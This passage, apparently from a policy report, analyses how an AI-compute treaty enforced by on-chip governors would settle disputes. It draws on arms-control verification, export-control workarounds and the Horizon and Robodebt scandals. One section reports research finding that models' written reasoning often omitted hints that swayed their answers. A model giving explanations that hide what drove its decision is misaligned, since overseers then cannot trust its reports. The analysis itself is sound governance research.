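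The European Union went further and regulated the code itself. Article 36 of its Data Act applies to smart contracts that carry out data-sharing agreements. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the software must match the agreement, control who has access, keep records of its code and transactions, and include a safe way to terminate or interrupt it. The agreement is thus the standard for judging the code, as it would be under a text-first clause.

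The EU may soon repeal Article 36. The European Commission has proposed deleting it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise draft from May, kept the deletion on the grounds that nobody has clearly defined "consistency with contractual terms" and that a stop mechanism may be incompatible with blockchains whose records cannot change. The European Parliament's *Draft Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2026) would keep the article because deleting it would remove important minimum safeguards.

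The member states agreed their position on the package on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Article 36 was still law then, and no repeal can take effect until the member states and the Parliament agree on a final text. In a German news report the next day, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), Rudl expected the Council's position to cause debate.

Whatever happens to Article 36, the objections to it apply to a treaty too. A duty to keep the code "consistent with the text" would be just as vague unless the parties said how to test for consistency, for instance with agreed test cases. The duty to provide a stop mechanism is harder to transfer. Interrupting a smart contract usually leaves the money where it is, but interrupting a governor could either free the chip or lock it, so a drafter who copied the EU's wording would have to specify which should happen.

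### Making the formula the obligation

States can avoid much of the conflict by writing a formula into the treaty as the legal limit. New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and used a formula to count those on bombers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*, the parties counted the actual warheads on missiles but counted each deployed heavy bomber as one warhead.

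Everyone knew that one weapon per bomber was not the real number. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* puts a bomber's maximum load at 16 to 20 weapons. But neither side normally kept nuclear weapons on its bombers, so counting only loaded weapons would have given a total near zero. Counting stored weapons would have required inspectors to enter the bunkers. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2010), American officials said they had wanted a real count and that Russia had refused in order to keep inspectors out.

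Under the treaty, a base with 22 nuclear-armed B-52s counted as 22 warheads even if it stored hundreds. The federation estimated that the United States had about 2,100 deployed strategic warheads in 2010, but only about 1,650 under the treaty's rules. The United States therefore needed to remove about 100 warheads to reach the limit, compared with about 550 if the treaty had used the federation's estimate.

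This was not a violation, because the rule was part of the treaty. The two governments might argue about how many bombers there were, but not about how many warheads to count for each one. They had accepted a less accurate number in exchange for one they could check. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation defended the rule, arguing that the earlier START I had also undercounted bomber weapons and that the United States could still track Russia's bombers without inspecting their bases.

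A treaty on AI training could do the same with 6ND. Suppose it provided, "The computation of a training run is six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens." This would settle whether repeated operations count. The 70-billion-parameter run would come to 9.24 × 10^23 and be legal, however many operations the chips repeated. A program could still contain a bug, but anyone who knew the two inputs could check its result by multiplying three numbers.

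Even if a formula settles the conflict between text and code, the states might still dispute whether it serves its purpose. If a private model writes 6 trillion tokens and the company trains on the best tenth, producing and using the data takes about 1.76 × 10^24 operations in total. The formula still gives 9.24 × 10^23, because it leaves out the work of writing the tokens. If the states wanted to limit how capable a model could become, the company would have defeated that purpose while obeying the rule.

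American export controls show how quickly companies can exploit a formula. In October 2022, the US government restricted sales to China of powerful chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800, which exchanged data at 400, Asia Times reported. According to the law firm Simpson Thacher (2023), Nvidia kept its China chips just outside the rule by cutting their connection speed but not their peak processing performance.

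The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes these rules, dropped the connection speed test in October 2023. Nvidia had designed the chips around that test, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The new rules relied mainly on "total processing performance", which SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the chip industry, defines as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers used. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800, the score at which a licence became necessary.

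A second threshold, for smaller chips, required a licence for any chip that scored at least 1,600 and had a performance density (the score divided by the chip's area) of at least 5.92, as Rhodium Group explains. Officials wanted to stop buyers from assembling many small chips into a system as powerful as the restricted ones, according to Export Compliance Daily. A FLOP limit has a similar weakness if a company can split one large training run into several small ones.

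Nvidia then designed three more chips for China, which SemiAnalysis described as right at the limits for both performance and density. Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst* listed the L2 at 1,544, just below the 1,600 threshold. It listed the more powerful H20 at 2,368 with a density of 2.9, about half the 5.92 at which the rule above would have covered it. The H20 could also move 4 terabytes of data a second to and from its memory. The processing formula left out this speed, which matters a great deal for running large models.

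As the article's title suggests, designing a chip to fit the formula was not a breach. The dispute was over whether compliant chips could still give China what the rules were meant to deny it.

The American bureau could rewrite its formula within a year, without the consent of Nvidia or China. The parties to a treaty would usually need each other's consent, and a state whose companies had learned to work around the formula would have good reason to refuse. New START kept its bomber rule until the treaty expired. If a treaty makes a formula binding, it should set a date for reviewing the formula and specify whether the old one still applies if the parties cannot agree on a replacement.

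## Deciding who may interpret the treaty and its code

Most precedence clauses leave some questions of interpretation open. Under a text-first clause, for example, somebody has to decide whether "training" includes the repeated forward step that took the 70-billion-parameter run over the limit. If the treaty gives nobody that power, each government will interpret the term for itself, and the approvers will decide in practice by signing or refusing to sign new code.

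A single blocked run can raise a factual question for engineers and a legal question about what the treaty means. Whether a government broke the treaty, and how the others should respond, are partly political questions. Treaties have assigned such questions to several kinds of body, and the engineers who maintain the policy code would be a new kind.

| Body | Who sits on it | What it can decide | Whether one party can block it | Speed |
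|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral consultative commission | Officials of the two governments | Anything both governments accept | Yes | Days if they agree, otherwise no limit |
| Technical secretariat | International staff under a director-general | Facts, such as what the chips did | Not the finding, but a state can refuse access | Weeks to months |
| Political council | Delegates of member governments | Compliance and the response to a breach | Yes under consensus, no under majority voting | Days to years |
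| Court or arbitral panel | Judges or arbitrators | The meaning of the text, and whether a state broke it | Not once the state has accepted jurisdiction, though it may ignore the ruling | Usually a year or more |
| Engineers who maintain the code | Staff working for the approvers | Formally nothing, but in practice whatever the specification leaves open | Each approver can refuse to sign | Hours to days |

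### Commissions that need both sides to agree

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against each other's missiles. It banned developing, testing and deploying space-based defences, and defined a missile defence system as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. An agreed statement attached to the treaty said that if either side created a system that relied on other physical principles, such as a laser, the two governments were to discuss specific limits on it.

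In October 1985, President Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, announced on television that the treaty allowed the United States to develop and test such systems. The State Department's legal adviser, Abraham Sofaer, argued that the ban covered only the kinds of component that existed in 1972, because the agreed statement would have had no purpose if the ban already covered lasers. Critics answered that the word "currently" left the definition open to later technology, and that the agreed statement was obviously meant to stop either side from deploying lasers at the fixed land sites where the treaty allowed some defences.

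The treaty had a Standing Consultative Commission where the two governments could discuss ambiguous situations, but it could settle them only if both agreed. The Reagan administration announced its new, broader reading without first seeking agreement there. The effective resistance came from Congress. Senator Sam Nunn reviewed the record of the Senate's 1972 debate and concluded in 1987 that the senators had approved the narrower reading. Congress then refused to fund tests that depended on the broader reading, and the Clinton administration formally dropped it in 1993.

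Even if the states controlled the policy code jointly, a government could cite a new interpretation to justify refusing to sign a correction, and a commission that decides by consensus could not overrule that government.

In a later dispute, the two sides disagreed about the facts. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing one, which it later identified as the 9M729. Russia said the missile's range was 480 kilometres. According to American intelligence officials, Russia had tested it well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, and then over shorter distances from a mobile launcher. The treaty permitted such tests from a fixed launcher for missiles meant for ships or aircraft.

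The treaty's Special Verification Commission met in 2016 and 2017 without settling the matter. It had no investigators of its own, the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, and the United States did not want to reveal how it had tracked the tests. In January 2019 Russia showed the missile's launcher and canister to foreign military officers, but they could not determine the missile's range by looking at it. The United States left the treaty that August. Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer abide by it either, as Scher and colleagues note.

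This commission lacked evidence that both sides could examine without exposing their intelligence sources. Signed records from governors would give another commission such evidence. The records would help in a dispute over how many operations a run took. They would help much less if one government accused the other of tampering with the governors, because the two sides would then disagree about the records themselves.

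### The 150-kiloton limit

The closest precedent for a contested calculation is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1974. It limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, the energy released by about 150,000 tons of TNT. Neither side had access to the other's test sites, so each inferred the size of an explosion, called its yield, from the seismic waves it produced.

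The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report for the US Congress, explains how the Americans did this. They measured the strength of the waves as a magnitude, m, and solved an equation for the yield, Y, in kilotons:

m = A + B log Y + C

The logarithm is to base 10, A and B are constants, and C corrects for differences between test sites. The Americans had fitted the formula to their own tests and to French tests in the Sahara, and calibrated it for Nevada. The rock deep under Nevada is hot and absorbs much of the waves' energy. The main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, sits on old, cold rock that transmits the waves well. An explosion there produces a larger magnitude than an equal one in Nevada, so the formula overstates its yield unless the correction is large enough.

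In the report, a calculation by the seismologist Lynn Sykes and his colleagues sets the correction at 0.35. The US government classified the constants it used, but 0.75 was a common value for B in open research. With that value, leaving out the correction adds 0.35 ÷ 0.75, or about 0.47, to the logarithm of the estimated yield. Since 10^0.47 is about 2.9, a 100-kiloton test would be estimated at about 290 kilotons, and every test above about 51 kilotons would look like a violation.

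American officials applied a correction and increased it several times as the evidence grew, so the argument in practice was over how large it should be. If they used 0.2 when the right figure was 0.35, they would estimate a test of exactly 150 kilotons at about 240.

In March 1987, President Reagan told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. The Office of Technology Assessment read the evidence differently. With the 0.35 correction, and with surface waves included where data existed, the six largest explosions at the Kazakhstan site between 1976 and 1986 averaged 149.7 kilotons. Depending on the method, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 might have had estimates above the limit, and the same method put about as many American tests above it. If a country tests right up to a limit, about half of those tests will have estimates slightly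 above it even if every one is legal.

Officials also described the uncertainty misleadingly. The Defense Department testified that its estimates could be wrong by a factor of two, so a test that read as 150 kilotons might really have been 300. But according to the report, a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of reading as 150 or less, and the chance of this happening twice in a row was about one in 1,600. Random error is of little use to a cheat, who can't know which way the next measurement will fall. A systematic error, such as a bug that makes governors halve every count, would be useful if the cheat knew about it and the other side didn't.

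Scientists outside the government could join the argument because the United States had published the yields of enough of its own tests for anyone to estimate the relationship between magnitude and yield in Nevada (Evernden and Marsh, 1987). Ringdal and Marshall (1989) analysed all 96 explosions reported at the Soviet Union's Shagan River site between 1965 and 1988, using the usual magnitude and two other measures of size. Publishing test data for an operation counter would let outsiders check it in a similar way.

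The treaty's protocol already provided part of the remedy by requiring each side to give the other geological data and the yields of two calibration tests from each distinct testing area. But this exchange would begin only after ratification, and the Senate had held back its consent partly because it doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests well enough. Even after the exchange, neither side could have independently checked the yields the other reported.

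In 1988 the two governments ran a joint experiment in which Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August and American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan on 14 September. The Americans placed an electrical cable in a hole beside the bomb and calculated the yield from the properties of the rock and the speed at which the spreading shock wave crushed the cable. Both explosions were meant to yield between 100 and 150 kilotons. If they did, the results agreed with the size of the correction that seismologists had already estimated from a distance.

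A new protocol in 1990 gave each side the right to make such measurements at any test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, and created a Bilateral Consultative Commission. The Senate consented unanimously, and the treaty entered into force that December, 16 years after it was signed. The Soviet Union had held its last nuclear test in October, so the Americans never used the new right on a Soviet weapon test.

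The two governments agreed on a better measurement, so neither had to concede that its formula was wrong or accept an outside judge, and the old argument lost most of its importance. States could do the same with governors far more cheaply. Engineers from both sides could write a small training job, work out by hand how many operations it needs, and run it on chips in each other's data centres. The test would immediately expose a governor that counted each operation twice.

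Such a test would not show whether repeated operations should count. The nuclear case had a minor version of this problem, because the two countries had no precise shared definition of which energy from an explosion belonged in the yield. The difference was small enough to ignore, but counting a repeated forward step adds a third to a training run's total.

Because nobody can predict exactly how large a nuclear explosion will be, the negotiators also agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, though the other side could ask for consultations. A treaty on training computation could include a similar understanding for runs that slightly exceed the limit because of a measurement error.

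### Keeping findings apart from verdicts

At the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), inspectors report what they find, and a board of 35 governments decides whether it amounts to non-compliance. In November 2003, the agency reported that Iran had concealed nuclear activities for many years. The board did not formally find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005, by 22 votes to one with 12 abstentions. Governments had spent much of the intervening time negotiating with Iran, which partly explains the delay. The board again found Iran in breach in June 2025, by 19 votes to three with 11 abstentions, the day before Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites.

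An inspector who had to announce a breach might hesitate if doing so could lead to war. Dividing the work between technical staff and governments lets the staff publish a finding while governments are still arguing about what to do. But it also lets governments put off an awkward decision, and a company whose chips had wrongly stopped could not wait two years for that decision.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) at first gave its investigators in Syria narrower powers. They could say whether somebody had used a chemical weapon, but not who. A separate body, run jointly with the United Nations, named those responsible until Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017. In June 2018, OPCW members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation's own staff identify the users. The staff's first such report, in April 2020, blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks. A year later,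 the members voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights.

Syria and Russia rejected the findings but couldn't stop the vote, because the OPCW can decide by a two-thirds majority. The United States and China would probably not accept majority voting in an AI treaty, since other members could then vote to cut off either country's access to its own chips. They could still accept a joint technical staff that could publish a count without either government being able to suppress it.

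### What MIRI's technical body could change alone

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would set up a political council and a technical secretariat. The Executive Council would start with only the United States and China and would decide by consensus. The Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work under a director-general, whom the council would appoint for four years and could recall. Any council member could veto the technical body's decisions.

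If waiting would create a security risk, though, the director-general could act alone and immediately change the FLOP limits, the size at which a group of chips comes under monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Lowering the training limit from 10^24 to 9 × 10^23, for example, would at once make the 70-billion-parameter run illegal, even without its repeated operations. A thirty-day change is also long enough to matter, because the thousand-chip cluster in the earlier example needed only 29 days to reach 10^24.

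This power would be much more useful against under-enforcement than over-enforcement. A bug that hides illegal runs is plainly a security risk, but a government would struggle to argue that a bug that stops legal runs is one too. The power also covers the limits, not the method of counting towards them. The technical body would have to propose a change to the definition to settle whether repeated operations count, and either the United States or China could veto it.

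Under the draft, a division of the technical body, with a representative from each party, would interpret the limits on AI research and answer questions from researchers, organisations and governments. A scientist could therefore ask, before starting an experiment, whether it was allowed. The draft gives no body the same express duty to interpret "training run", although an advance answer would be at least as useful to a company about to spend months on one. Drafters could fix this by extending the division's powers to the counting rule.

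A government that receives a complaint would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to give an explanation. If that did not settle the dispute, the complaining government could ask the Executive Council to rule on it. The draft sets no deadline for the council's ruling and does not provide for a court. As long as the council had only two members, each could probably block a ruling against itself, but a smaller country would have no such protection.

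These gaps matter because a ruling, or the lack of one, could lead to sanctions or, as a last resort, sabotage or military force, all of which the draft allows in response to dangerous violations. Scher and colleagues hope that the short deadlines will persuade governments to wait for a ruling before they act. Governments would have more reason to wait if the council had a deadline too, and if the technical body had to publish its view of the facts before the council voted.

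### Courts, arbitrators and engineers

A court can rule against an unwilling government, so it is the natural place to settle an ambiguous term permanently, but courts are slow. Cambodia brought its case over the temple of Preah Vihear in October 1959 and won in June 1962. The blocked model would be obsolete by the end of a case that long.

A determined state can also disable a standing court. The World Trade Organization's appeal body stopped hearing new cases in December 2019, after the United States had blocked appointments to it for more than two years. A treaty could avoid this by naming a pool of arbitrators at the start and letting an outside official fill empty seats.

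The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960, between India and Pakistan, divides decisions in a way that might suit an AI treaty. A neutral expert, who must be an engineer, decides technical differences about dams and water flows, and a court of arbitration decides legal disputes. But in 2016 India wanted the engineer to decide a disagreement over two hydroelectric projects, while Pakistan wanted the court to decide it. The World Bank, which helps make the appointments, paused both requests and then let both proceed in 2022. India refused to take part in the court's proceedings.

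Repeatedly referring questions onward could easily cause the same dispute, so a treaty that divides the work between engineers and lawyers also needs to name one person or body to decide, quickly and finally, which group answers each question.

The engineers who maintain the code will settle hundreds of small questions of interpretation long before any government notices a disagreement. Many of their answers will be harmless, and a treaty can include a simple rule to catch the harmful ones. If a proposed change to the code would alter the result of any test case the parties have agreed on, it goes to the interpretation body. Otherwise, the engineers and approvers can handle it themselves.

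No single group of engineers should be able to switch chips off, even if its interpretation is correct. Baker and colleagues advise caution with verification systems that also serve as enforcement tools, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

### Whether an AI system could interpret the treaty

An AI system could answer a question about the treaty in seconds, working from the treaty's own words instead of a specification. *Treaty-Following AI*, by Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi, proposes a related idea, that governments deploy AI agents that carry out instructions loyally but refuse any action that would breach a designated treaty. An agent handling a country's logistics, for example, would check each planned step against the treaty and decline the forbidden ones. Other governments could then trust the agent's conduct without watching everything it did.

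The two authors consider two ways for an agent to interpret such a treaty. It could apply the Vienna Convention's ordinary rules, or the states could write special rules of interpretation and set up an arbitral or judicial body for the purpose. The authors would hold the deploying state responsible for what its agents do, rather than treat the agents as legal actors with duties of their own. One attraction is that agents built this way might not exploit treaty loopholes that agents without such a constraint could.

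If a governor used a model like this, the treaty's wording would itself be the instruction, but what the governor enforced would still depend on the model's interpretation of that wording. Two models, or two versions of the same model, can produce different interpretations of the same sentence. The company that trained the model would therefore have chosen an interpretation, and no one could point to the line of code responsible. The likely suppliers are also the American and Chinese companies whose training runs the treaty would limit.

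Experiments give a mixed picture of how well language models interpret law. In *Not Ready for the Bench* (2025), Abhishek Purushothama and colleagues asked models whether ordinary terms covered particular situations. The answers could change drastically with the format of the question and matched people's judgements only weakly or moderately. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The model followed precedent and ignored how sympathetic the defendant was, while the judges did the reverse.

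Posner and Saran repeated the exercise in *Silicon Formalism* (2026) with a newer model, GPT-5, and a car accident case in which 61 judges had to choose which state's law applied. They report that the model reached the legally correct result every time and the judges about half the time. That is impressive, and newer models may well be better. But the researchers could grade the answers because the case had a correct result, whereas the hardest disputes under a treaty would be those in which the negotiators had never agreed on one.

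A model's explanation may also leave out what determined its answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints to test questions and looked at cases where the hints had changed the models' answers. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Both models are old now, and judges can conceal their reasons too. But a government that lost a case would want to know whether something irrelevant, such as the language of the question or the name of the country, had swayed the decision, and the model's explanation would not be enough to reassure it.

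For these reasons people should keep the final say, at least over ambiguous terms. Models could still help before the treaty is signed. Each side could have its own models apply the draft to the agreed test cases, in English and in Chinese, with the questions phrased in many different ways. Wherever the answers disagreed, the negotiators would have a reason to review the wording.

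## Running a dispute while the chips keep enforcing

Whoever has the power to interpret the treaty will need weeks to do so, and the governors will keep applying the installed code in the meantime. Suppose they have stopped the 70-billion-parameter run at 10^24 FLOP because they count the repeated forward step. The thousand-chip cluster from the earlier example would need less than seven more days to finish. If the dispute takes 60 days, the company either waits two months to do a week's work or, if the chips are unblocked, finishes the model long before the ruling. The treaty therefore has to specify how the dispute runs and what the chips do until it ends.

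### From the complaint to the decision

The company's government would first send the other parties a notice that identifies the chips, the time of the block, the version of the code and the result it disputes. The notice shouldn't have to name the cause, because the company may not yet know whether a bug or a disputed reading of "training" caused the block. This step fails if the government won't complain on the company's behalf, perhaps because it wants something else from its rival. If the chips under-enforce the treaty and allow a run it bans, there may be no notice, because the company has no reason to report its own violation.

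The chips' records then have to survive until someone can examine them. Petrie and Aarne suggest storing logs on the device and exporting them only after an incident, like an aircraft's black box, and they want each governor to have room for months of logs. They roughly estimate that a description of everything one chip computes would grow by 10 kilobytes a second, or about 25 gigabytes over a 29-day run, which is easy to store.

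The bigger risk is that the company erases evidence by accident. In the FLOP counter that Petrie and Aarne sketch, each chip switches off and on before a new job to clear its memory, and its count resets to zero. A company that gave its idle chips other work could lose some of the evidence for its own complaint. The treaty should require the company to save the records within a day and send hashes of them to the other side, which would expose any later change without revealing the contents.

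An archived copy of the exact code version is useful only if some chip will still run it. Governors would normally not load a version older than the one they have, and each version would expire, perhaps after three months. If the approvers issued an unrelated update during the dispute, ordinary chips would soon be unable to run the code that caused the dispute. The parties should therefore set aside a few machines that can still run each old version.

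Engineers from both sides can replay the disputed case on those machines. Small computing clusters that rival states secure jointly, as Baker and colleagues propose, would suit this job. The engineers can feed the recorded operations to the preserved code, see whether it gives the same count, and rerun short stretches on real chips to check that the record is accurate. Repeating the whole run would take another month and, if the rival government is right, would break the treaty a second time.

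Rerunning even a short stretch of computation may not give the same numbers. Chips often add numbers in whatever order is fastest, which can change the result. Baker and colleagues give the example of a chip whose integers stop at 127. If it adds 50 to 127 and then subtracts 50, it gets 77, because the first sum stays at 127. If it combines the 50 and the −50 first, it gets 127. They list six obstacles of this kind and think engineers could remove all of them by fairly simple methods. The list covers running a finished model. Training may be harder to repeat, although Google trained its first Gemini model on fully deterministic infrastructure.

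Small differences in the results should have little effect on a FLOP count, because the total depends on which operations the chips performed. They could matter more for a check that infers the type of work from power use or memory traffic. A small test cluster can also miss a fault that appears only at scale. In the earlier example, the governors with 20 megabytes for their list of counts would fail on a run with 700,000 chips but work on a run with a thousand.

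After the replay, the engineers report what the code did and whether it followed its specification. For the double-counting bug, they would report that the code recorded 10^24 operations when the chips had performed 5 × 10^23. For the repeated forward step, they would report that the code followed its specification and that a quarter of the 10^24 operations were repeats. The report should stop there and leave the meaning of "training" to the interpretation body. If one side's engineers refuse to sign, a neutral engineer should be able to publish the report anyway, with the objections attached.

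The interpretation body next decides what the text requires. Its ruling will be most useful if it gives a specific result for the case, such as a lawful count of 7.5 × 10^23 at the moment of the block, because engineers can test code against a number. A ruling that exempted "reasonable efficiency measures" would probably lead to another dispute.

The final decision has to specify what the chips should do, who must sign the necessary code and by when. A treaty with a 60-day limit might allow ten days for the replay and the technical report, and most of the rest for the legal question. The treaty also needs a rule for a missed deadline, and whichever side that rule favours will have a reason to go slowly. The rival will ask for extensions if the block continues after day 60, and the company's government will ask for them if the block lapses. The rule could favour the side that did not cause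 the delay, but someone would have to decide which side caused it.

### Proving the block was wrong without revealing the run

The best evidence that a run was lawful is the run itself, but the company may refuse to show it because its training code and model design are trade secrets. Some runs will also be state secrets. A government whose chips wrongly stopped might have to choose between losing the case and revealing the design to its rival.

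Petrie and Aarne suggest a way around this for false alarms. The developer would instead build and hand over a minimal example, a different workload that is clearly lawful and sets off the same alarm. This would work very well for the double-counting bug. Two chips that perform 3,000 harmless operations and report 5,000 are enough to prove the fault without revealing anything about anyone's model.

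But the example proves only that the code can be wrong. Suppose a governor checks for traffic patterns typical of AI training and wrongly classifies a weather simulation as training. A company that was training a forbidden model could submit the weather simulation as its example. Some faults appear only on very large clusters, so they have no small example. Each published false alarm also reveals a little more to potential cheaters about how the check works. Petrie and Aarne already expect that a state could keep modifying a forbidden workload until it passed this kind of check.

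Another test therefore has to check whether the fault in the example also occurred in the real run. The jointly secured cluster could process the secret logs and output only yes or no. Baker and colleagues treat a yes-or-no answer as the least a compliance test can reveal, and warn that even a few kilobytes of output might leak an algorithm.

If that answer doesn't settle the matter, they would let people examine the run in stages. The company's own employees would go first, since they may already know the secrets, and the rival's inspectors would read the code only as a last resort. Baker and colleagues describe a room in which an employee reads the company's declarations on a screen that neither side's representative can see. This keeps secrets from the rival and makes it harder for the company to intimidate the employee.

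A government might refuse all of this. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, others can presume that an uncooperative state is hiding a violation. That presumption would be too harsh for a government that had supplied a working example and offered the yes-or-no test, but fair for one that had offered nothing.

Secrecy is much less of a problem in the dispute over the repeated forward step. The company only has to admit that it repeated the step, which is common practice, and the rest of the argument is about what "training" means.

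### How a computer's answer became proof

When the evidence is inconclusive, the side with the burden of proof loses. Two scandals, one in Britain and one in Australia, show what can happen when that burden falls on people who can't inspect the system.

In 1999, the British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, in its branches. The self-employed subpostmasters who ran most branches generally had to repay any shortfall Horizon showed, and the Post Office could prosecute them itself. Courts wrongly convicted hundreds of them in Horizon cases, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*.

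Lee Castleton, who ran a Post Office branch in Bridlington, called the helpline 91 times about shortfalls he could not explain. The Post Office sued him for about £25,000. He could not afford a lawyer, and in 2007 a judge accepted the figures from its Horizon software and ruled against him. Castleton also had to pay £321,000 in legal costs, which bankrupted him. The ruling became a reason to trust Horizon in the next dispute, and a public inquiry later heard that the Post Office had fought the case partly to send a message to other subpostmasters.

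A later incident shows how a false shortfall could arise. In October 2015, a subpostmaster in Dalmellington, Scotland, tried to record a transfer of £8,000 in cash between branches. The screen appeared to freeze, and pressing Enter again repeated the transfer. Horizon recorded four transfers, totalling £32,000, for one bag of money, so the accounts were wrong by £24,000. An engineer with the logs could find the repeated entries, but a subpostmaster could see only that money was missing.

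English law made such errors harder to challenge. Until 2000, anyone who relied on a computer record in a criminal trial had to prove that the computer was working properly. The Law Commission had concluded in 1997 that this requirement served "no useful purpose". Without it, courts would presume that computers, like other machines, were working properly unless someone produced evidence to the contrary. The commission did not expect this to burden defendants too heavily, but Mason argues in *Evidence from computers* that in practice they had to show why the computer was wrong.

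They seldom could. A member of the House of Lords explained in Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* that the evidence they needed was usually inside the system, and only the Post Office and Fujitsu had access to it. In December 2019, a High Court judge ruled that Horizon had contained bugs that could cause false shortfalls. Parliament overturned most of the remaining convictions by legislation in 2024.

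The presumption was still in place after the scandal when the British government asked for views on it in January 2025, in the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). In its press release about the consultation, the Ministry warned that requiring prosecutors to prove that every device works could slow down trials, and suggested that text messages might need different treatment from software-generated evidence. It also blamed the convictions on deliberate failures to disclose evidence, which changing the presumption would not have fixed by itself.

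The presumption was still law in February 2026. That month, Baroness Chakrabarti and several other peers proposed an amendment on it, according to Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). A minister, Lord Stockwood, said work was under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion", according to GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*.

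Old cases remain difficult even after everyone accepts that software can fail. In mid-2026 the Post Office was opposing appeals by people convicted after using Capture, a program that preceded Horizon. Flinders reported in *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* that the Post Office argued nobody could be sure how far those convictions had relied on Capture's figures, and that other evidence existed. An independent advisory board rejected this reasoning. States could avoid a similar argument by recording which version of the code produced each certificate and each block.

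Australia's Robodebt scheme had a different defect. The law based most welfare payments on a person's income in each fortnight. From 2015 to 2019, the scheme took people's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income they had reported.

Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost the job, and claimed benefits for the other half while truthfully reporting no income. The tax records would show A$26,000. The system would average this to A$1,000 a fortnight across the whole year, including the fortnights in which the person earned nothing, and calculate that the government had overpaid.

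People could correct the figure with payslips, some several years old. If they didn't reply or couldn't find the payslips, officials treated the average as proof of a debt. Before the scheme, officials investigated about 20,000 such cases a year, but the automated system could start that many in a week. In 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million of that.

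One of those people, Deanna Amato, received a demand for about A$2,750, and the government took her tax refund towards it. When officials later obtained her pay records, they found she owed A$1.48. In November 2019, the government conceded in court that the averages it had used could not establish her debt.

It could have learned this far earlier. In March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaged income did not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, so no higher body considered the question in public, and officials kept using averages against everyone else.

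A replay would probably have exposed Horizon's repeated transfers, but replaying Amato's case would have produced the same false debt, because the system did what its designers intended. The mistake was in the rule they gave it, and finding that mistake required comparing the rule with the statute. A treaty dispute therefore needs both a technical and a legal finding. The legal finding also has to apply to every chip with the same code, or a government could lose one case and keep enforcing the faulty rule in all the others.

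Governments can reasonably accept a governor's count until someone gives them a reason to doubt it, because nobody could prove every count correct. A minimal example of the suspected error, or a large gap between the count and an estimate made by another method, should be enough to shift the burden of proof, even without a complete explanation.

After that, each side should have to prove what it is in a position to know. The engineers who maintain the code should disclose its known faults and show that none of them affected the run. The company's government should prove the facts about the run, by a confidential test if necessary. A party that hid a known fault should lose the benefit of the presumption altogether.

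### What the chips do in the meantime

The treaty also needs an interim rule for what the chips do while the dispute is pending. The table applies four possible rules to the 70-billion-parameter run on the thousand-chip cluster.

| Interim rule | What happens to the run | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Keep blocking | It stays at 81% until the decision | A lawful run loses 60 days |
| Allow under observation | It finishes in about a week | The model exists before anyone has ruled on it |
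| Allow a capped amount, such as another 10^23 operations | It continues for about three days and stops again, still unfinished | Companies could use repeated complaints to collect extra computation |
| Revert to the last agreed version | It finishes if the older code left out repeated operations | The older code may contain security flaws |

Every rule except the first needs new signed instructions, even if a court has made a binding interim order. The approvers should therefore sign limited releases in advance or give the interpretation body a key that can authorise such releases.

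Reverting to older code is especially awkward. Aarne and Petrie generally assume that governors will refuse to accept an earlier version, because otherwise a state could prove that it had installed the latest rules and then secretly return to the old ones. The approvers would therefore have to reissue the old code under a new version number. Reissuing it would help if the dispute began with an update that started counting repeated operations, but not if the code has always counted them.

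A dispute can also outlast the code. If a version expires after three months and the dispute begins in the third, the chips will lock down or switch to a more restrictive set of basic rules before day 60 unless someone extends the version. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a majority of approvers, or even a single one, could grant an extension. If an extension requires a majority of three approvers, two of them could hold it up to extract concessions from the third.

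If the chips only report, the interim rule must specify what governments may do with the disputed report. Baker and colleagues suggest that governments first ask for clarification, then investigate the suspicious site more closely. In extreme cases, they could demand that the accused state switch off some or all of its clusters, at a high economic cost.

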